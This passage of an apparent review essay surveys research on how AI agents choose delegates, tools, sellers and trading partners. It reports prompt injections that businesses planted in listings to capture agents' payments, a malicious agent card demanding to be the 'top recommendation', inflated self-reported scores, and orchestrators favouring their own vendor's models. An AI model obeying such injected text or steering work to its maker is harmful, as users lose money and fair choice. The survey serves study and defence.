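Here N is the number of models in the pool and k is the number from the orchestrator's vendor. The formula subtracts one from each because the orchestrator is not among its own peers. If 3 of 11 models come from the orchestrator's vendor, random selection would give that vendor 2/10, or 20%, of the delegations. An orchestrator that sends it 40% has a ratio of 2.

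In DecisionBench no vendor had more than two models, so an orchestrator choosing at random would pick the other model from its own vendor, if there was one, 10% of the time. The shares below are calculated from the published ratios.

| Orchestrator | Its only sibling | Delegations | Share to sibling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 52 | 36.5% | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 18.5% | 1.85 |
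| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 594 | 15.3% | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 14.8% | 1.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 7% | 0.70 |

Gao and colleagues describe Anthropic's models as neutral but give no figure. The ratio for DeepSeek V4 Pro means little because it comes from 5 delegations, where chance predicts about 3. GPT-5.5 chose its sibling 19 times, where chance predicts about 5. This is unlikely to be luck, although several of those choices may have come from the same task. The paper reports the same count, 594, for two models, which may be a coincidence or an error.

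A ratio above 1 can result from good judgement rather than bias. Gemini 3 Flash sent 15% of the work to its only sibling, Gemini 3.1 Pro, possibly because that model was among the best on GAIA and cost only about $0.06 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its weaker sibling less often than chance would predict. If a bias towards Google's models explained the pattern, both ratios should be above 1.

Quality is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.5's choice of GPT-5.4, which the researchers place in a lower tier. GPT-5.4 may have been chosen because it was cheaper, or because GPT-5.5's training data contained more about OpenAI's models than about others. Familiarity could be a reasonable basis for the choice if it helped GPT-5.5 write better briefs. Users still have reason to care why it chose an OpenAI model, because OpenAI earns money from each call to its models.

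The chance rate is also a poor baseline when some models are more attractive than others. Orchestrators from other vendors sent a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic's and Google's models. If the chance rate were 10%, an Anthropic orchestrator that chose a Claude model 10% of the time would have a neutral ratio of 1. But if other vendors' orchestrators chose that model 20% of the time, the Anthropic orchestrator would be favouring its own vendor less than they did. A fairer test would compare each orchestrator's choices with those of other vendors' orchestrators, or hide the names and show only the records.

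### Preference for strong and popular models

An orchestrator can also prefer a model because it is powerful or well known. In a pilot study for *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 sent most of its work to GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relied heavily on GPT-5. *ToolOrchestra* attributes GPT-5's choices to "self-enhancement bias", the overuse of related models, and Qwen3-8B's to a habit of picking the strongest model regardless of cost or usefulness. In the main experiments, GPT-5 again favored GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 4.1 relied mostly on GPT-5.

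The results of those experiments only partly fit the labels. When GPT-5 could call other models as well as basic tools, its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, fell from 35.1% to 21.2%. Its choices were clearly poor, but they don't necessarily show self-preference, because GPT-5 could have called itself and instead mostly called a smaller model from the same family. An attempt to save money would produce the same pattern, and the average cost per question did fall from 30 to 18 cents.

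The other orchestrators provide little evidence of self-preference. Qwen3-8B had larger Qwen models available but relied on GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 had no other Claude model to choose, so the experiment could not test whether it favoured its own vendor.

Choosing the strongest model also improved scores. With access to other models, Qwen3-8B's score on the same exam rose from 4.7% to 30.6%, while its cost per question rose from about 1 cent to 28 cents. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 19.8% to 34.6%, and its cost per question fell from 76 to 53 cents because GPT-5 was cheaper than Claude.

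Qwen3-8B did overspend, though. Su and colleagues trained a copy of it with rewards for answers that were correct, cheap, fast and in line with the user's preferences. The trained version scored higher, at 37.1%, for a third of the cost, at 9 cents per question. It also spread its calls more evenly across the available models and tools.

Smirnova and colleagues found that the orchestrator in their study preferred popular models. The specialised models available to it were from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and users can "like" them. For image captions, the orchestrator always chose the same well-liked model, which had an accuracy score of 0.284. Another model scored 0.315 and used slightly less energy, but had only 44 likes.

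The researchers call this a bias of the language model, but they also say that HuggingGPT by default prioritises the models with the most likes, so the framework's design may explain much of the preference. Their test without likes tells us more about the language model itself. In the object-detection experiment, it chose DETR-R-101 in 99.8% of cases because it treated this model as better than DETR-R-50, although the descriptions contained nothing to support this.

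With that guess, accuracy was 71%, compared with 65% when the orchestrator saw the likes. For questions about pictures, accuracy was 41% with or without the likes. A simple program that picked the most accurate model within an energy budget reached 53% on those questions, and it chose in 7 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the language model. But the researchers had measured every candidate on questions from the same dataset, which is much easier to do for captions and object detection than for the open-ended work people give to agents.

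### Self-reported and attested quality

Measured records help only if they are accurate. If orchestrators choose the candidate that reports the highest quality, candidates can win work by exaggerating. Prakash (2026) shows in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* that choosing by self-reported scores can be worse than choosing at random, and calls this the provenance paradox.

Suppose four route planners have true quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The first three report their scores honestly, and the last one claims 0.95. An orchestrator that trusts the claims always picks the last planner and gets a quality of 0.4, while a random choice gets 0.7 on average. Choosing by self-reported score is worse than choosing at random whenever the candidate with the highest claim has below-average true quality.

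Prakash simulated ten candidates, three of which exaggerated heavily. The average quality was 0.55 when the orchestrator chose by claimed scores, 0.68 when it chose at random and 0.95 when it chose by "attested" scores. The last result was almost guaranteed, because an attested score in the simulation was simply the true quality. Claimed scores did worse than random choice in only ten of the 36 combinations of pool size, share of dishonest candidates and degree of exaggeration that Prakash tried. Most of those ten had at least 30% dishonest candidates and moderate or large exaggeration.

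A small test with real models gave weaker results. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku limited to answers of one or two sentences. The limited version claimed the highest quality. Over ten tasks, choosing by claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, while random and attested choices both scored 9.30. Sonnet judged the answers, and the attested method always chose Sonnet. The test gives no sign that attestation beats random choice, but it shows how a weaker candidate can get all the work by reporting one false number for its quality.

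Prakash proposes labelling each quality score to show whether the candidate reported it, the orchestrator's own software observed it in earlier calls, a named third party confirmed it, or an outside benchmark measured it. An orchestrator could then ignore unsupported claims or give them less weight. A score for writing code should count for little when the job is planning a route, and an old score may no longer apply after the candidate is updated.

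The proposal describes how to label a score but does not include a system for issuing or checking attestations. Such a system would need testers whose results orchestrators trust, and orchestrators would still have to use the scores well. In DecisionBench, the measured records came from the researchers, who had no reason to favor any model, yet most delegations went to a peer that the records did not rank first.

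### Manipulated agent cards

A supplier can steer an orchestrator's choice with the wording of an agent card or with false scores, much as it can with a tool description. The risk may be greater with an agent, because it may receive a detailed brief and decide how to carry it out.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains to see how common such manipulation is, and found 310 valid cards. Two people independently judged each card by its text alone and agreed on 97%. After discussing the rest, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for readers to make its agent their "top recommendation" for certain financial tools.

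Serious manipulation therefore seems rare on the public web, which still has few competing cards. The criteria for suspicious cards also covered exaggerated or unsupported claims of quality, so the cards flagged were not necessarily attacks. The probe could not reach agents inside company networks. An agent whose card is harmlessly worded can also still misbehave once it is given work.

The study did not test whether suspicious cards won more work. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had two older models choose among agent cards for 106 flight bookings. The models picked the card with the longer or more positive description about 84–98% of the time. Newer models or other kinds of requests might give different results, but the finding agrees with the evidence that praise influences how models choose tools.

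Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested a way to screen cards before an orchestrator reads them. The screening first checks that a card has the required fields, then uses fixed rules to look for warning signs such as hidden characters or suspicious addresses. A separate language model judges whether the text is misleading or meant to influence the reader. This model has no tools or memory, so it cannot take any action even if a card's text manipulates it.

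How well the screening works depends heavily on which model acts as the judge. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of 600 manipulated versions of real cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On 260 artificial cards, detection rates ranged from 92% for GPT-5.5 to 26% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model.

Even GPT-5.5 made more mistakes on the cards from the public web. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the harmless cards, so an orchestrator that rejected every card it flagged would lose nearly half the legitimate candidates. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues suggest that operators could hold flagged cards for further review, which makes sense if someone has time to review them.

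An orchestrator can't tell from a signature or from screening whether a plausible claim on a card is true. To find out whether a route planner can plan for pianos, it would need to test the planner or see a record of the planner's earlier work.

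## How agents choose trading partners

When the household-move agent chooses a removal firm, it is choosing a counterpart whose own agent negotiates for a higher price, while the user wants a lower one. The household-move agent might still choose much better than a person would. Someone moving house may give up after phoning three firms, but an agent could ask thirty firms the same questions about pianos and stairs in a minute and compare all the answers. Firms would then have to compete on price and quality, because a worse offer would lose to a better one.

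*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents could help customers find what they want. Businesses rarely publish every combination they can supply, so customers have to ask, which takes time. Two agents can have that conversation with almost no time or effort. But the benefit depends on agents searching widely, comparing what they find and being hard to mislead, and on sellers agreeing to deal with them.

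### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Researchers, nearly all of them at Microsoft, built a simulated marketplace to test how agents behave. Every customer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. The assistant searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives their proposals and accepts one by paying. At the start, the assistant doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

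The customers and businesses were invented. One set of businesses consisted of Mexican restaurants and the other of contractors, and the larger version of each market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. V is the value of having the whole request met, set at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who wants a terrace and a band gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant with both, but loses $9 by paying $9 at one without a band. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. The scoring gives no credit for near misses,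 even though a real diner might enjoy the flautas without a band.

The researchers calculated what simple rules would achieve, as benchmarks. One rule picks at random among businesses that sell the right items, and another picks the cheapest of them. Neither takes amenities into account. A third picks at random among businesses that have both the items and the amenities. The upper limit is the result of always picking the cheapest business that has both.

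With an ordinary keyword search, six commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than both rules that ignore amenities, evidently because they had learned something useful by asking. When each assistant instead received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the upper limit. The shortlist explains much of that result, because choosing among three good candidates is far easier than finding them among 300. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, did badly with both methods. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much, with no apparent criterion.

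When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, although a longer list should help an agent that compares options well. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal setting. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more as the list grew, but its results did not improve.

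Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's context and make the earliest proposals more likely to be poor. They think the decline may come from their market's design combined with these agents' limits, and may not occur in every such market.

### The cost of taking the first offer

The assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received without comparing later ones, a tendency called first-proposal bias. Across the models, they chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time.

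Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage and that all models show this bias. But in their own results, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage. When the third proposal rarely wins, small changes in its share also change the ratio a lot. If the first wins 90% of the time, the advantage is 30-fold when the third wins 3% and 15-fold when it wins 6%.

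A simple calculation shows how much an agent could lose by taking the first offer. Suppose each offer's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first offer averages 0.5, while the best of n offers averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.83 for five. The same calculation works for prices. If removal firms' quotes are spread evenly between £1,000 and £1,500, the cheapest of n quotes averages £1,000 + £500/(n + 1).

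| Quotes compared | Average price of the cheapest |
|---|---|
| 1 | £1,250 |
| 2 | £1,167 |
| 5 | £1,083 |
| 10 | £1,045 |
| 30 | £1,016 |

An agent that takes the first quote pays £167 more on average than one that waits for five and takes the cheapest. Each extra quote saves less than the one before. The second saves £83, the fifth £17 and the tenth less than £5, so the agent needn't wait for thirty.

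These figures apply only if firms quote the same prices no matter how agents choose. If agents usually take the first offer, a firm that replies quickly has little reason to keep its price down. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would gain more from faster responses than from better offers. The user could then lose more than £167, because firms might never offer the cheap quotes.

The simulated customers in this experiment may have lost little by accepting the first proposal. The three businesses in a companion test of list position were identical, and if the same was true here, the first proposal was as good as any other. But an agent that pays before the other proposals arrive can't check this, and its instructions were to find the cheapest offer that met the whole request.

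In the companion test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three businesses, regardless of the businesses' order in the search results. Search results arrive together, whereas proposals arrive one at a time and the agent can pay at any moment. This suggests making agents wait for several proposals before they pay. A marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline and release them together in random order. Reid Smith's 1980 contract net had such a deadline for bids. An agent's developer could get much the same effect with ordinary code that blocks payment until five quotes have come in or an hour has passed. Neither remedy was part of the experiments.

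All these results come from models available in October 2025. Vendors have since released many successors, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

### Misleading descriptions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some falsely claimed to have 50,000 satisfied customers or awards such as a mention in the Michelin guide. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive descriptions contained prompt injections, text written to look like instructions to the agent. In one version, the business ordered agents to choose it, and in a stronger one it announced an emergency and told them not to contact its competitors.

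| Model | Fake awards, popularity and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake awards and popularity claims | Often took every payment |
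| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

The models ranked differently on different tests. GPT-4o handled a long list of businesses best but was among the easiest to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to deceive, but in some conditions it always accepted the first proposal.

The lies were also crude. A model has much more reason to suspect an emergency notice in capital letters than a plausible description. The small OpenAI models in Wang's tool experiments preferred tools described in ordinary sales language, so a model that ignores a false Michelin award may still be influenced by well-chosen adjectives.

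### Choices among products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied only how an agent chooses a product, without any conversation with sellers. Their mock shop showed eight products in two rows of four, with real Amazon listings for items such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The agent looked at the page and put one product in the basket. In the main experiments, the only requirement was that the product suit a typical person.

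An agent that chooses a product is only partly choosing a seller. The agent's choice of stapler decides which brand gets the sale, but all eight staplers came from the same shop, so the agent had no reason to consider whether the shop delivers on time or pays refunds. A user who hires a removal firm is paying mostly for the firm's reliability. *Magentic Marketplace* is closer to that case, although its businesses always delivered whatever the agent bought.

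The newest models almost never failed when the user stated a budget, colour or brand. They were less reliable when they had to identify the better product without such instructions. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed 25% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 63%. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. Larger differences reduced the errors considerably.

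A shopper loses very little by overlooking a 1% discount, but the harm to competition may be greater. Sellers often compete through small price cuts, and they have less reason to make them if many agents won't notice.

Position had a much larger effect. For each kind of product, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' order, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They estimated the effect of each feature with the same type of statistical model that Li and colleagues used for tools. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how often each model would choose a given position if all eight products were identical. An even split would give every position 12.5%.

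| Model | Top left | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |

All three agents preferred the top row but disagreed about the columns, so no single position is best for all of them. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. The effects also persisted when the agent received a plain list of data and no image, so the page layout doesn't explain them. It is unclear why GPT-4.1 and Gemini showed so little position bias in the Microsoft experiment, but that test had only three options instead of eight, and the agents could question the businesses before buying.

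The agents were less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one with an endorsement such as "Overall Pick". Higher ratings, more reviews and lower prices also made them more likely to choose a product, but the size of these effects varied greatly between models. A related study, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop and found that these also shifted agents' choices substantially.

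Sellers can exploit such preferences. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI system data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite a product's description once. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. The gain was statistically significant in a quarter of the experiments. For a product with an average share of 12.5%, that means a fifth to a half more sales. Rewritten tool descriptions brought larger gains in *ToolTweak*, perhaps because a shopping agent also sees prices and reviews, which a new description doesn't change.

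### Concentration of demand

When many people delegate their shopping to the same model, its preferences can determine market shares. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. If the three models served equal numbers of shoppers, the Fitbit would get about 32% of sales. Each additional 10% of all shoppers who switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude would raise the Fitbit's share by two percentage points, with no change to the watch. In the stapler trials, no model chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow products.

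These shares probably overstate the danger, because the agents had no information about the user. Real shoppers differ in budget and taste, so an agent that knows their preferences should spread its purchases more widely. But agents would still send users who just ask for "a good stapler" to the same few brands.

A model update can also change demand suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference changed from the bottom row to the top row, and market shares shifted substantially. A small manufacturer could lose much of its business after such an update without learning why.

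### Bargaining and matching

Once the agent has picked a removal firm, it may still have to negotiate a price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, agents bargained for both buyers and sellers. As in Project Deal, some models got significantly better deals than others. Some agents lost their principals money by overspending or accepting unreasonable deals, which is another reason to enforce a price cap in ordinary code.

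First-proposal bias also makes bargaining harder, because an agent that stops at the first offer has no alternative if the price is too high. If it already had a quote for £1,150, for example, it could turn down a firm that asks £1,450.

Some markets pair people up through a central mechanism instead of leaving them to bargain one by one. The best-known method is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose Ali and Beth want to move on the same Saturday, and two removal crews, North and South, are free. Both households prefer North, and both crews prefer Ali's smaller flat. Both households apply to North, which provisionally accepts Ali and rejects Beth. Beth then applies to South, which accepts her. The result is stable, meaning no household and crew would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Under this method, no household can get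 a crew it likes better by misstating its preferences.

Both guarantees rely on what the participants report. If Ali's agent is taken in by South's sales language and ranks South first, Ali gets South and Beth gets North. The match is stable according to the reported rankings, but Ali and North would both rather have each other. The theorem shows that a household can't gain by lying, but it doesn't ensure that an agent knows the household's true ranking or reports it. Hoshino and colleagues observe that an agent's behaviour may vary with its prompt and model, so the same household could get a different crew after a change of wording. The mechanism also needs a ranking in advance, which is a problem for users who discover their preferences only when they see a proposal.

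### Shops that refuse agents

The seller also has to accept the agent. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes a wide range of policies. eBay's user agreement bans agents from buying for people without eBay's permission. Delta has no system that lets outside agents book flights on its website. Walmart works with Meta on the shopping agent Muse, but Walmart's checks that visitors are human have blocked Muse, which Walmart says was unintentional. Zillow, a property site, also admits that its defences sometimes block agents it allows.

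Some websites may block agents because of a default setting. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, lets site owners set separate rules for search engines, bots that collect training data and agents acting for users. Since 15 September 2026, its default for new sites has blocked agents on pages that show advertising. A shop owner who keeps the default could turn away customers' agents unintentionally.

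A blocked agent searches less widely, however well it reasons. The user may not be able to tell whether the block was deliberate or accidental, because in both cases the agent fails to finish. Worse, the agent may buy elsewhere and leave the user thinking it compared every shop.

Amazon has refused agents more openly than most. Meta launched its AI assistant Muse on 8 September 2026, and within two weeks Muse users were seeing a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta declined. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login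 details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment details, which it keeps in secure storage.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Its position is slightly awkward because Amazon's own Buy for Me feature purchases products from other brands' websites, as Engadget notes.

### Amazon and Perplexity

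The question of permission has reached court in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional assistant that can shop. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release in 2025 that the assistant was not welcome. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

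Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon, finding that it accessed accounts with users' permission but not Amazon's. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned that order. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms.

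In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Amazon first had to show that Perplexity itself had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the panel, concluded that the user had accessed them, using the assistant as a tool, so the court did not decide whose permission counts. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer and did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might also have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

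An older ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), still favours platforms. The same court held in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their login details, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Judge Smith distinguished the case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. A developer whose own servers contact the shop directly might therefore be in a weaker position than Perplexity. The panel left open whether a developer with more control over its assistant could count as accessing the shop's computers.

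At this preliminary stage, a user's permission was enough to defeat a claim of hacking, but the decision doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. The panel stated that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort law.

Both companies' analogies are partly convincing. Perplexity likened its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, which is convincing for software that does only what the user asks. But the assistant also decides which listings to open, and Amazon argued that this autonomy makes it different from a browser. Amazon's comparison to delivery apps fits best when the developer runs its own business between the shop and the customer.

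Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. That is plausible, since the agents Allouah and colleagues tested sometimes missed the cheapest item. But the panel found the harm to Amazon's reputation too speculative, partly because it was unclear how much customers would blame an assistant they had chosen themselves.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim might be viable, concerning the conduct of Perplexity's employees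 (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

### Paying for access

Commercial agreements may settle access sooner than the courts. Xataka's *Amazon está negociando con Meta abrirle la puerta a Muse*, relaying a Fortune report, describes talks between Amazon and Meta on readmitting Muse about two months after the block. The main obstacles are search results and advertising. Amazon earns money when shoppers see sponsored products, and an agent that buys exactly what its user requested and leaves doesn't generate that income. Showing ads to agents may not solve this, because agents in experiments by Allouah and colleagues were less likely to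 choose a product when they saw it labeled "Sponsored".

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that he is open to outside agents if there is a good "exchange of value", and that few customers shop this way so far. Muse is still large enough to matter to retailers. Meta said that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by the company's third-quarter results, and the average Muse purchase exceeds $200.

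Meta plans to charge retailers a commission on each sale that Muse helps to close. This would make Muse an intermediary between shops and customers, much like the delivery apps in Amazon's comparison. It would also give Meta a reason to favour shops that pay over cheaper ones that don't. A user who asked Muse for the best price would need to know which shops it had left out and how much each of the others was paying Meta.

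## How an agent can know whom it is dealing with

Suppose the household-move agent has chosen a firm called Pennine Removals, whose agent quotes £1,150 and asks for a £300 deposit. A directory shows an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. Before paying, the household-move agent needs to know whether it is dealing with the agent that sent yesterday's quote, who would owe the refund if no van came, and whether the firm does good work.

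### Identity, binding and reputation

Identity here means being the same agent as before. An agent usually proves it with a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public. The household-move agent sends a random number, Pennine's agent signs it with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A correct signature shows that the signer is either whoever held the secret key yesterday or someone who has stolen it. The signature would still be correct if the firm had changed the model or its instructions overnight.

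Binding connects an agent's signing key to a principal, such as a registered company, and reputation is a record of past behaviour. Good evidence on one of these points doesn't guarantee good evidence on the others. Pennine's agent could sign correctly for a month and still belong to someone who invented the firm. If a company register confirms that Pennine exists and controls the key, the user knows whom to sue, but the firm may still have a history of damaging customers' belongings. An accurate 4.8 rating can also mislead, because the founder could have sold the key last week to a buyer who has never moved furniture.

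### The Sybil attack

Ratings also depend on who the raters are. In a Sybil attack, which the computer scientist John Douceur described in 2002, one party poses as many different people or organizations.

Suppose Pennine's five real customers each gave it 2 out of 5. The owner opens 45 fake accounts that each give it 5, and the average rises to 4.7. If an account and a review together cost a penny, all 45 cost 45p, and one stolen deposit of £300 would cover that more than 600 times. Ratings are reliable only when faking them costs more than the fraud would earn. Shops had problems with fake reviews long before AI agents existed, but a language model can write thousands of them in different styles at almost no cost.

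When identities are easy to create, a dishonest seller can also escape a bad record. If complaints lower its rating, the owner can drop the name and start again under a new one. Buyers therefore have good reason to be wary of any agent without a history, including honest newcomers.

### ERC-8004 and its ratings

The largest public attempt to give agents identities and ratings is ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. A blockchain is a shared public ledger that no single operator can rewrite. The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores scores, which anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can submit. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Owners can transfer the tokens,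 and scores attach to the agent's number, so a buyer also gets the agent's ratings.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It reports 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings, but no confirmed deployment of the validation registry. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. About a fifth of registered agents had at least one rating.

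The ratings are hard to interpret because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. Under the label "review", some use 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. Hundreds of entries on Base are revenue figures in dollars. An agent that averages all of these gets a meaningless number, and one that anybody can change. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a single new rating x moves the mean to any target t:

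x = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would lower its mean to 0, and the registry accepts far larger numbers. Capping scores at 100 would prevent this attack but not slower ones. Among scores that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent would need one extra rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90. Submitting that rating costs about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than a third of a cent on Base.

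The standard is designed for users to choose which reviewers to count, and its specification warns against averaging everyone's scores. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to identify trustworthy reviewers do not yet exist.

To look for false reviewers, researchers traced the address that first sent each reviewer the currency needed for transaction fees. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to a common source, then recalculated the ratings without their reviews.

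| Blockchain | Rated agents | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Across the three chains, about 82% of rated agents lose all their ratings. But a shared source of funds doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. The method excludes only funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), so a currency exchange that pays out from an ordinary address could link thousands of strangers. The actual share of false reviewers could be well below the flagged share.

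Exchanges are unlikely to explain most of the pattern, given how the reviewers behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one of these accounts then stopped rating agents. The operator sent the money through a smart contract, so the method behind the table would have missed this case, which is one of the clearest.

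For agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged ratings may come from automated scripts that fill the registry rather than from sellers promoting themselves. Either way, they would be of little use to an agent checking a removal firm.

### Whether buyers use the ratings they see

Even accurate ratings help only if buying agents pay attention to them. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market based on Akerlof's lemons model. Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers and used them to advertise poor cars as better ones, giving each seller a different writing style. Buyers saw a few listings at a time, with the price, a description and the seller's reputation, but not the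 car's true quality.

After each purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's sellers fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller with a new identity that started at 0.8.

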